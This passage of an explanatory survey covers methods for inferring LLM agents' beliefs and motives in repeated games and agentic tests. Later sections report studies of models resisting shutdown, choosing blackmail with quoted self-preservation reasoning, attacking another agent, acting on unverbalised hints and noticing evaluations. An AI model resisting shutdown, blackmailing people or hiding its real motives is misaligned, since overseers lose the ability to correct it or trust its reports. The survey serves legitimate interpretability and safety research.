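| ALLC | 0.168 | 40% |
| RANDOM | 0.049 | 67% |
| GRIM | 0.032 | 82% |
| TFT | 0.084 | 88% |

The action settled much later, at a median of 98%. This conflicts with the earlier studies in which reasoning models' decisions were set near the start and the rest of the text had little effect.

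The differences between the coefficients are small, and even a large difference wouldn't prove that the belief caused the action. If the model reviews the history and then calculates the payoffs, the history could change the belief answer immediately and the action answer a few sentences later, even if the model never used the belief to choose the action. People usually write premises before conclusions, and a model trained on their writing would probably do the same.

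The 98% figure has a further problem, which *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes for any method that stops a model early and forces it to answer. A model may need a certain sentence to reach its answer but almost always write that sentence late. Answers forced before then differ from the final one, even though the final one was predictable all along. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that sentence could be a payoff calculation near the end. If the model nearly always does the calculation and then defects, its decision is in a sense fixed long before the calculation, but forced answers would not show it until afterwards.

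Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by letting the model finish its reasoning. They go back to just before a sentence, generate 100 new continuations and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. They leave out continuations where the replacement sentence means much the same as the original. When they tested the same 14-billion-parameter model on ten difficult maths problems, forcing an answer made calculations look important, while generating new continuations made plans look important, along with moments when the model expressed doubt and backtracked. The same test on the round-fourteen trace would show whether sentence 34 led the model to defect or it would have defected anyway.

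### Deleting a sentence

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also measured how sentences depend on each other. They deleted one sentence, kept the rest of the reasoning word for word, and checked how much the model's predictions for the later text changed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities $P$ for the next token and the new ones $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

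The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the model originally gave "Defect" 90% and "Cooperate" 10%, and the deletion made them equally likely, the divergence would be about 0.37. The researchers averaged the divergence over the tokens of each later sentence.

Deleting a sentence naturally affects the next few sentences most, so they compared each pair of sentences with other pairs the same distance apart in the same round. They counted two sentences as linked only if the effect was at least eight times the average for that distance. In round fourteen, deleting sentence 11, where the model first noticed the pattern of cooperation, affected later sentences in which its belief settled. The sentences about the opponent were densely linked because the model had gone through the history several times. The sentences leading from the belief to the decision formed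 a simpler chain.

A strong link means the later text was harder to predict without the deleted sentence. The model might still have made the same move, because the rest of the reasoning, including any argument for defecting, is still there. The method can also miss sentences that matter. If the model counts the opponent's moves three times, deleting one count may have almost no effect, since the other two remain.

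Bogdan and colleagues tried a related method that leaves the sentence in place but blocks its influence on later text. Its results agreed only modestly with those from new continuations, with a mean rank correlation of 0.20 over 20 reasoning traces. They consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different things and the continuations are noisy. An analyst should still be wary of a map of "key" sentences based on only one method.

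### Looking for words the model doesn't write

With the questions after each sentence, the researchers can find only what they thought to ask about. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, is a way to look for other concepts. It turns the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words.

An older method, the logit lens, treats the activations of a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and converts them directly into word probabilities. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, this assumes that a concept already has the form it will have at the output, and the results are unreliable in early layers. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. It averages these effects over many texts to obtain a matrix:

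$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Multiplying them by $J_\ell$ translates them into the terms of the final layer, and the model's usual last step then converts the result into words. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns that the top word is closer to something the model could go on to write about than to a prediction of the next token.

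In round seventeen of a game against TFT, the lens produced "exploit" and related words 605 tokens before the model first wrote that the opponent might be trying to exploit it. Its output also included words that never appeared in the text, such as the Chinese word for retaliation. The model then gave up the idea that the opponent was playing TFT, and it defected.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues then tracked seven groups of related words through all 250 games. Words about exploitation appeared in the lens but not in the written reasoning in 73.9% of rounds, and words about punishment in 70.6%. This happened in only 2.4% of rounds for words about reciprocity, such as "mirror" and "forgive", because the model usually wrote them down.

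This evidence falls well short of showing that the model hides its real motives. The researchers counted a word if it was among the lens's top 20 at any point in the reasoning. A trace of 3,000 tokens gives a word 60,000 places to appear in each layer, so it can easily turn up somewhere. We would need to know how often unrelated words, such as words about the weather, appear by chance. The method also matches only exact words, so if the model writes "take advantage of", the method records that it hasn't written "exploit", even though it has expressed the idea.

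Comparisons between opponents are safer, because the same word list applies to all of them. Words about punishment appeared in 70.4% of the segments of a trace against TFT, which retaliates, and in 59.4% against ALLC, which never does. The difference is in the expected direction, but the rate against ALLC suggests that the words often reflect something more general, such as the type of game. The researchers propose removing these concepts from the activations to see whether the model stops defecting, but they haven't done this yet.

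The choice of words can decide whether the lens seems to work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested it on a task with a known answer, predicting whether a model would go on to write a certain marker. The score was the probability that a random case with the marker ranks above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The median score over four sets of prompts was 0.531 with one word list and 0.717 with a longer list that compared two groups of words. An analyst who tries several lists on a game log and keeps the most interesting one could find what looks like a hidden motive in almost any agent.

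### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that beliefs come before actions, while Sobotka and colleagues find only a weak link between the two. These findings are compatible because a belief can come before an action and have only a small effect on it, and the lagged coefficients are small. Sobotka and colleagues also found signs of the same order inside the model. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40.

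The larger difference is probably that one group studied models that had to answer immediately, while the other studied a model that wrote out its reasoning. Once a model has written "the opponent has always cooperated", that sentence is part of its input when it chooses a move. Sobotka and colleagues did something similar when they put the decoded beliefs into the prompt, which changed the models' actions much more than the internal estimate alone did. The models' payoffs didn't reliably improve, just as the 14-billion-parameter model did no better against TFT when it wrote out its reasoning.

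Further results fit this explanation. Sobotka and colleagues gave the verbal tests to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in a scratchpad before answering. Both stated more accurate beliefs, and their preference for particular letters mostly disappeared. GPT-5.4 mini, without a scratchpad, still preferred one letter, in its case B. Acting on its stated beliefs would have improved GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of trials in games with two actions, but in 28.1% of trials in games with three. So the gap between belief and action depends on the model, the game and whether the model reasons in writing.

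The two groups also mean different things by belief. Sobotka and colleagues mean the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can extract, whether or not the model uses it. This definition makes it easy to find beliefs that have little effect. Tirapongprasert and colleagues mean the model's answer to a question about the text it has just written. That text also leads to the action, so the answer and the action are likely to be related. Researchers could separate these explanations by running a single model on the same games with and without written reasoning, and using both kinds of probe each time.

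### Using these methods on a game log

Outside researchers can apply internal probes, steering and the Jacobian lens only to models whose weights are public. For the leading commercial models, they have to rely on verbal probes and whatever reasoning the provider releases. The models in these two studies are small compared with those systems, and the opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other two-player games all followed fixed rules. It isn't clear whether the same patterns would appear in a long negotiation between agents that adapt to each other.

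With open weights, a researcher can recover a model's activations almost exactly after a game by running the text through the model again, so it isn't necessary to store them all during play. Storing the activations of all layers for the 14-billion-parameter model would take about half a megabyte per token at two bytes per number, or about two gigabytes for 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Recovering them later requires a log with the exact prompt, the full reasoning and the model version. If a summary has replaced part of the reasoning, the activations for the missing sentences can't be recovered.

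## Testing rival explanations of the same trace

Suppose an agent and its opponent cooperate in every round of a long Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent may be generous, or it may be selfish and cooperating only to avoid punishment. Both explanations fit every move, and both would fit another hundred rounds of mutual cooperation equally well.

### Generous or afraid?

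A generous agent counts its own points plus $w$ times its opponent's. If it is sure that the opponent plays ALLC, which always cooperates, cooperation is worth $3 + 3w$ a round and defection is worth 5. The agent therefore cooperates only if $w$ is above 2/3.

A selfish agent cares only about its own points. Let's say it values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now, and that it doesn't know whether its opponent plays ALLC or GRIM, which would punish a single defection for the rest of the game. Its discounted totals are:

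| Plan | Against ALLC | Against GRIM |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/0.1 = 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 5/0.1 = 50 | 5 + 0.9/0.1 = 14 |

If the agent gives GRIM a probability of $q$, constant defection is worth $50 - 36q$ on average. Cooperation is better when

$$30 > 50 - 36q, \quad\text{so}\quad q > \tfrac{20}{36} \approx 0.56$$

The agent can't do better by cooperating for a while and then defecting, since that earns a weighted average of the same two totals.

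Many other combinations of goals and beliefs would produce the same moves. For example, an agent that gives its opponent's points a weight of 0.2 cooperates if $q$ is above about 0.41.

We can tell the generous agent and the selfish one apart by announcing the last round. GRIM can't punish a defection in that round, so the selfish agent defects, while the generous one still cooperates. The selfish agent has no reason to defect earlier, because the threshold of 0.56 applies in every round before the last.

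This test only shows whether $w$ is above 2/3. The agent with $w = 0.2$ gives a little weight to its opponent's payoff, but it also defects in the last round. An LLM agent that cooperates in that round might have overlooked the announcement or simply repeated its earlier moves.

### What more observations can settle

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. They represent the goals as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and the agent's strategy as a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Some of these are useless as explanations. For example, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a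 reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, but this convention for picking one answer doesn't show that the agent has that goal.

Observing the agent in more situations can help distinguish rival explanations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates ambiguity that doesn't matter, such as whether every reward is doubled, from ambiguity that remains only because we have seen the agent in too few environments. It gives a method for choosing environments to remove the second kind. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one. It proves that their behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can reveal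 the reward function up to a constant.

In a repeated game, changing the announced chance of another round has a similar effect. For an agent that doesn't otherwise discount the future, a continuation chance of $\delta$ works like a discount factor, and the selfish agent cooperates if $q > 1/(2\delta)$.

| Chance of another round | Probability of GRIM above which a selfish agent cooperates |
|---|---|
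| 90% | 56% |
| 80% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 71% |
| 50% or less | It never cooperates |

An agent that still cooperates when the chance is 40% isn't selfish in this sense. If a selfish agent cooperates at 80% but defects at 70%, it must believe that the probability of its opponent playing GRIM is between 62.5% and 71%. These conclusions hold only if the agent calculates correctly and the announcement doesn't change its belief about the opponent.

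The assumption that the agent calculates correctly is hard to avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns it into a policy $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so even complete knowledge of the policy can't rule out a single reward function. An agent that always cooperates, for instance, could be any of these:

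| What it wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It cooperates regardless of what it wants |
| To cooperate | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid cooperating | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Points for itself | It takes the action that earns it fewer points in that round |

The agent in the last row passes the test for generosity because it cooperates even in an announced last round, where cooperation always earns it fewer points than defection.

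Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such explanations, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By that measure, the first three explanations in the table are only slightly longer than a description of the policy itself. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, with the opposite goal and a planner that pursues the opposite of its goal.

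They also argue that sensible explanations of human behaviour are longer than the odd ones, because they have to specify each bias in detail. This is a conjecture supported only by qualitative arguments, and the lengths depend on the programming language. But the mirror image is enough to show that we can't identify an agent's goal by simplicity alone.

They address this problem by adding "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so people must share some such assumptions.

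We could offer an LLM agent a choice between 5 points and 3 points, with no opponent involved. If it nearly always takes the 5, we might assume that it also prefers more points to fewer in the game, which rules out the agent in the last row. Behaviour can't prove this assumption, but most people would accept it. We shouldn't assume much more, because Sobotka and colleagues found that models often failed to choose the best response to their own estimates of an opponent. A single cooperative move is therefore poor evidence of what the agent believes.

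### Replaying a decision with one input changed

Once we accept some assumptions of this kind, we can test the remaining explanations by replay. The model in the opening game first defected in round eight. It may have made a random error, inferred that the opponent never retaliates, or responded to the round number.

To tell these apart, we could replay round eight with three histories. The recorded history has seven rounds of mutual cooperation. In the "unpunished" version, the agent defected in round three and the opponent kept cooperating. The "punished" version is the same, except that the opponent defected in round four. It's best to write down the predictions before running anything:

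| Explanation | Recorded | Unpunished | Punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Rarely defects | Rarely defects | Rarely defects |
| Belief that the opponent never retaliates | Often defects | Often defects | Defects much less |
| Reaction to the round number | Often defects | Often defects | Often defects |

The useful comparison is between the unpunished and punished versions, because they differ in only one move by the opponent. The punished and recorded versions also differ in the agent's past behaviour, and a model might defect more just because the prompt shows that it has defected before.

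Each version needs many replays, because a single changed answer could easily be chance. We need about 290 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the defection rate from 30% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 30% to 5% takes just over 30 replays of each. If a model has open weights and answers in a single token, we can read the probability of defection directly. A model that reasons in writing may reach different conclusions each time, so we have to sample whole responses.

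Replaying the earlier rounds unchanged also helps, because it shows how likely the model was to defect in each one. If the chance was 12% in every round from one to eight, the model will defect at least once by round eight in 64% of games. In that case, nothing special happened in round eight, and it is more useful to ask why the model kept defecting afterwards.

An effect on one move can fade or grow as play continues, so the game should go on after the altered decision, with the opponent's program reacting to the new moves. If we played back the opponent's recorded moves, the agent would face an opponent that doesn't react to what it does.

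A good explanation should also predict the results of edits that the analyst hasn't tried yet. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test around this idea in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. In their system, CHIVE, an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's responses and runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts to explain it. For example, if misleading parameter names caused a coding mistake, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

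The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate with tools for reading the target model's activations than with the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues say that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, so the tools might help more with complicated ones. They sampled only 30 responses per prompt, so the difference between two rates can have a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points, and their method would miss many smaller effects.

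### Edits that change too much

An edit can easily change more than the analyst intended. If we change one of the opponent's past moves, we also have to update the scores and anything the agent wrote about that round. Otherwise the prompt might contain a defection next to a summary describing unbroken cooperation, and the contradiction might affect what the model does.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested a similar problem in written reasoning. They used scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing, and inserted sentences that might discourage it, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other reasoning traces had little effect on the final decision. When the researchers instead sampled sentences from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger,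 and for some kinds of sentence the behaviour disappeared.

A handwritten edit with no effect is weak evidence that the idea in it doesn't matter, because the model may have ignored a sentence that didn't fit the rest of the trace. Sampled sentences have larger effects, but these aren't necessarily more accurate measures of an idea's influence, because a sentence chosen for expressing an ethical concern may also contain a decision to do something else.

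Real play can give us more natural histories than edited prompts do. For example, we could program an opponent to retaliate and keep the games in which the agent happened to defect in round three. Those games may differ in other ways too, so it's still worth comparing them with edited prompts.

An odd history may also make the model suspect a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated workplace for coding agents, partly because models can behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. Gerson and Aditya warn in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* that test environments can be contrived in many ways.

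### Several motives at once

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson studied a case in which several motives seemed to contribute to one action. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main customer, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model added a warning about this to the email in 65% of runs, but never when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

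Removing the ethical content cut the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single edit. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible motives together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but lowered the rate once several other motives were gone. The researchers would have missed this effect if they had tested each factor only once, against the original prompt.

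How often the model gave a warning also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If the warnings served only to protect the victims, there would have been good reason to warn the reporter and the regulator too. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake played a part, although changing the recipient also changes the kind of email the model is writing.

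The model's own explanations would have been a poor guide. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, but the model endorsed many motives at once and cited another more often than ethics.

We can test whether two possible causes interact by running all four combinations of present and absent, but twelve causes have 4,096 combinations. AISI varied twelve factors in its own experiments and used statistical methods to estimate how much each affected unsanctioned behaviour. Six were non-strategic, and the other six were "strategic" factors, such as a threat to the model's continued operation, which should matter if the model is pursuing a goal of its own.

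### When self-preservation was the wrong explanation

Palisade Research designed an environment in which several models interfered with their own shutdown, as if they wanted to survive. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers read the reasoning of one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and formed a different explanation. The model seemed to treat finishing its task as the main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle.

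If the prompt makes clear that allowing the shutdown takes priority over the task, a model determined to survive should still resist, while one that had misunderstood its priorities should comply. When the researchers stated this priority, the resistance disappeared.

This rules out a drive to survive that is strong enough to override a clear instruction, at least for this model in this environment. A model with a weaker preference for staying on might still have complied. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also found that resistance to shutdown depended on how clear the instruction was. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input that sets out the model's general instructions.

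The same question arises in the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues studied. They took 20 reasoning traces ending in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations at each sentence. A model often returns to an idea after the sentence that first expressed it is removed, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the trace.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", usually stopped reappearing after one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them changed the decision very little, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. If a model were evenly split between blackmail and some other action, a divergence of 0.002 would mean a shift of about three percentage points. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude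 that the statements about survival were probably rationalisations.

This is good evidence about the sentences, but a model can act on a motive that it doesn't write down. Another experiment in the same paper shows how this happens in the 14-billion-parameter model from the opening game. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 reasoning traces in which it gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small steps, so no single sentence accounted for its effect.

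To test self-preservation as an explanation, we would have to remove the threat of shutdown from the blackmail prompt and keep everything else. That is difficult because the scenario is built around the threat. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, notes that the original scenario made harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goal. The scenario may therefore have encouraged the model to treat it as a puzzle to solve.

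Small samples add to the uncertainty. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for energy in 83.3% of trials with the default prompt, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. This suggests that framing matters more than any stable instinct, but the published averages and standard deviations fit only six trials per version, which would mean five attacks with the default prompt and one with the game prompt. If the framing had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

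### Do messages make agents steadier?

Lorè and colleagues combined many of these methods in their study of cheap talk, messages that don't directly affect a player's points or commit the sender to anything. They had four small open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B) each play four games against a copy of itself. The table shows the points a player earns.

| Game | Both choose A | I choose B, other A | I choose A, other B | Both choose B |
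|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmony | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The prompts framed each game in six ways: as a neutral interaction, a business rivalry, an environmental negotiation, a friendship, a team project or international relations. For every combination of model, game and framing, the researchers ran 100 ten-round games with messages and 100 without. In the games with messages, each agent wrote one short sentence before each move and saw the other's only after writing its own.

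Agents changed their action between neighbouring rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, they also chose A more often and earned more points. In some of the friendship and team framings, however, messages made Gemma or Falcon switch more.

The natural explanation is that messages helped the agents understand each other's intentions, but the switching without messages is hard to explain strategically. In Harmony, A earns more than B whatever the other player does, so a selfish agent and a generous one should both choose A every time. Yet Qwen switched in 99.8% of rounds. Lorè and colleagues suggest that a tendency not to repeat the last action could produce this pattern, but testing this would require varying how the prompt presented earlier rounds, which they didn't do.

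The games with and without messages also differed in other ways. Without messages, the model replied only with single letters. With messages, it wrote a sentence before each letter and had longer instructions, including a reminder that messages are tools for influencing the other player. Any of these differences might have interrupted the alternation.

To find out how the messages affected decisions, the researchers replayed each of 38,400 decisions from games with messages, keeping the history fixed and changing only the latest message. They read the probabilities of A and B directly and calculated the expected switching between neighbouring rounds. The table shows the reduction in switching in percentage points, so a negative number means more switching. The first column of figures comes from the full games, and the others compare each replay with one that has no current message.

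| Model | Full games with messages | Partner's real message | Irrelevant text | Irrelevant text as partner's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 83.2 | 12.9 | 7.4 | −8.2 |
| Granite | 73.5 | −0.8 | 2.4 | −10.9 |
| Gemma | 14.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.4 |
| Falcon | 8.3 | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.5 |

The irrelevant text was "The sky is blue. Grass is green. Seven is odd. Squares have four sides." It worked as well as a real message for Falcon and had more than half the effect for Qwen. Qwen also became just as steady when the researchers presented its own message as the partner's, so the effect didn't require new information from the partner.

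Lorè and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which both texts appeared as messages from the partner. Qwen's expected switching was 21.1 points lower with the real message than with the irrelevant one. Much of this gap arises because the irrelevant message made Qwen switch more. That message said that squares have four sides, which is a strange thing for a partner to say, and all four models switched more after reading it. A more natural message without strategic content, such as "Good luck this round", would be a fairer control.

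Replaying single decisions isn't enough, as Granite's results show. Messages cut its switching by 73.5 points over full games, but deleting only the latest message in the replays made almost no difference. The replayed histories already contained earlier messages and mostly steady play, which may have been enough to keep Granite steady. To test this, the researchers could stop the messages halfway through a game and let play continue.

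Another set of replays varied two possible causes together. Each replay set the partner's last action to A or B and replaced the partner's message with a promise either to seek mutual benefit or to put its own score first. The table shows how many percentage points the selfish message added to expected switching, compared with the cooperative one.

| Model | After the partner chose A | After the partner chose B |
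|---|---|---|
| Falcon | +39.8 | −0.8 |
| Granite | +19.9 | −12.7 |
| Gemma | +11.9 | −24.3 |
| Qwen | +3.2 | −3.6 |

For all four models, the effect of the selfish message depended on what the partner had just done, although the difference was much smaller for Qwen. Averaging over both histories would make the message seem to have almost no effect on Granite or Qwen. The edits weren't entirely natural, because they left out the scores from the latest round and, in round one, inserted the result of a round that had never happened.

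Finally, the researchers changed activations inside Qwen and Falcon and let the games continue. At each of several layers, they found the direction in the activations that separated the cooperative message from the selfish one, then removed the component along that direction whenever the model chose an action in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Doing this at layer 22 raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%. Qwen still chose confidently in each round, so it had gone back to alternating rather than choosing at random.

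This component clearly affects whole games, but it may not represent the meaning of the message. The two messages favour different actions, so the direction may partly encode a preference for A or B. The researchers didn't repeat the games with a random direction removed, so removing another component at the same layer might have had a similar effect.
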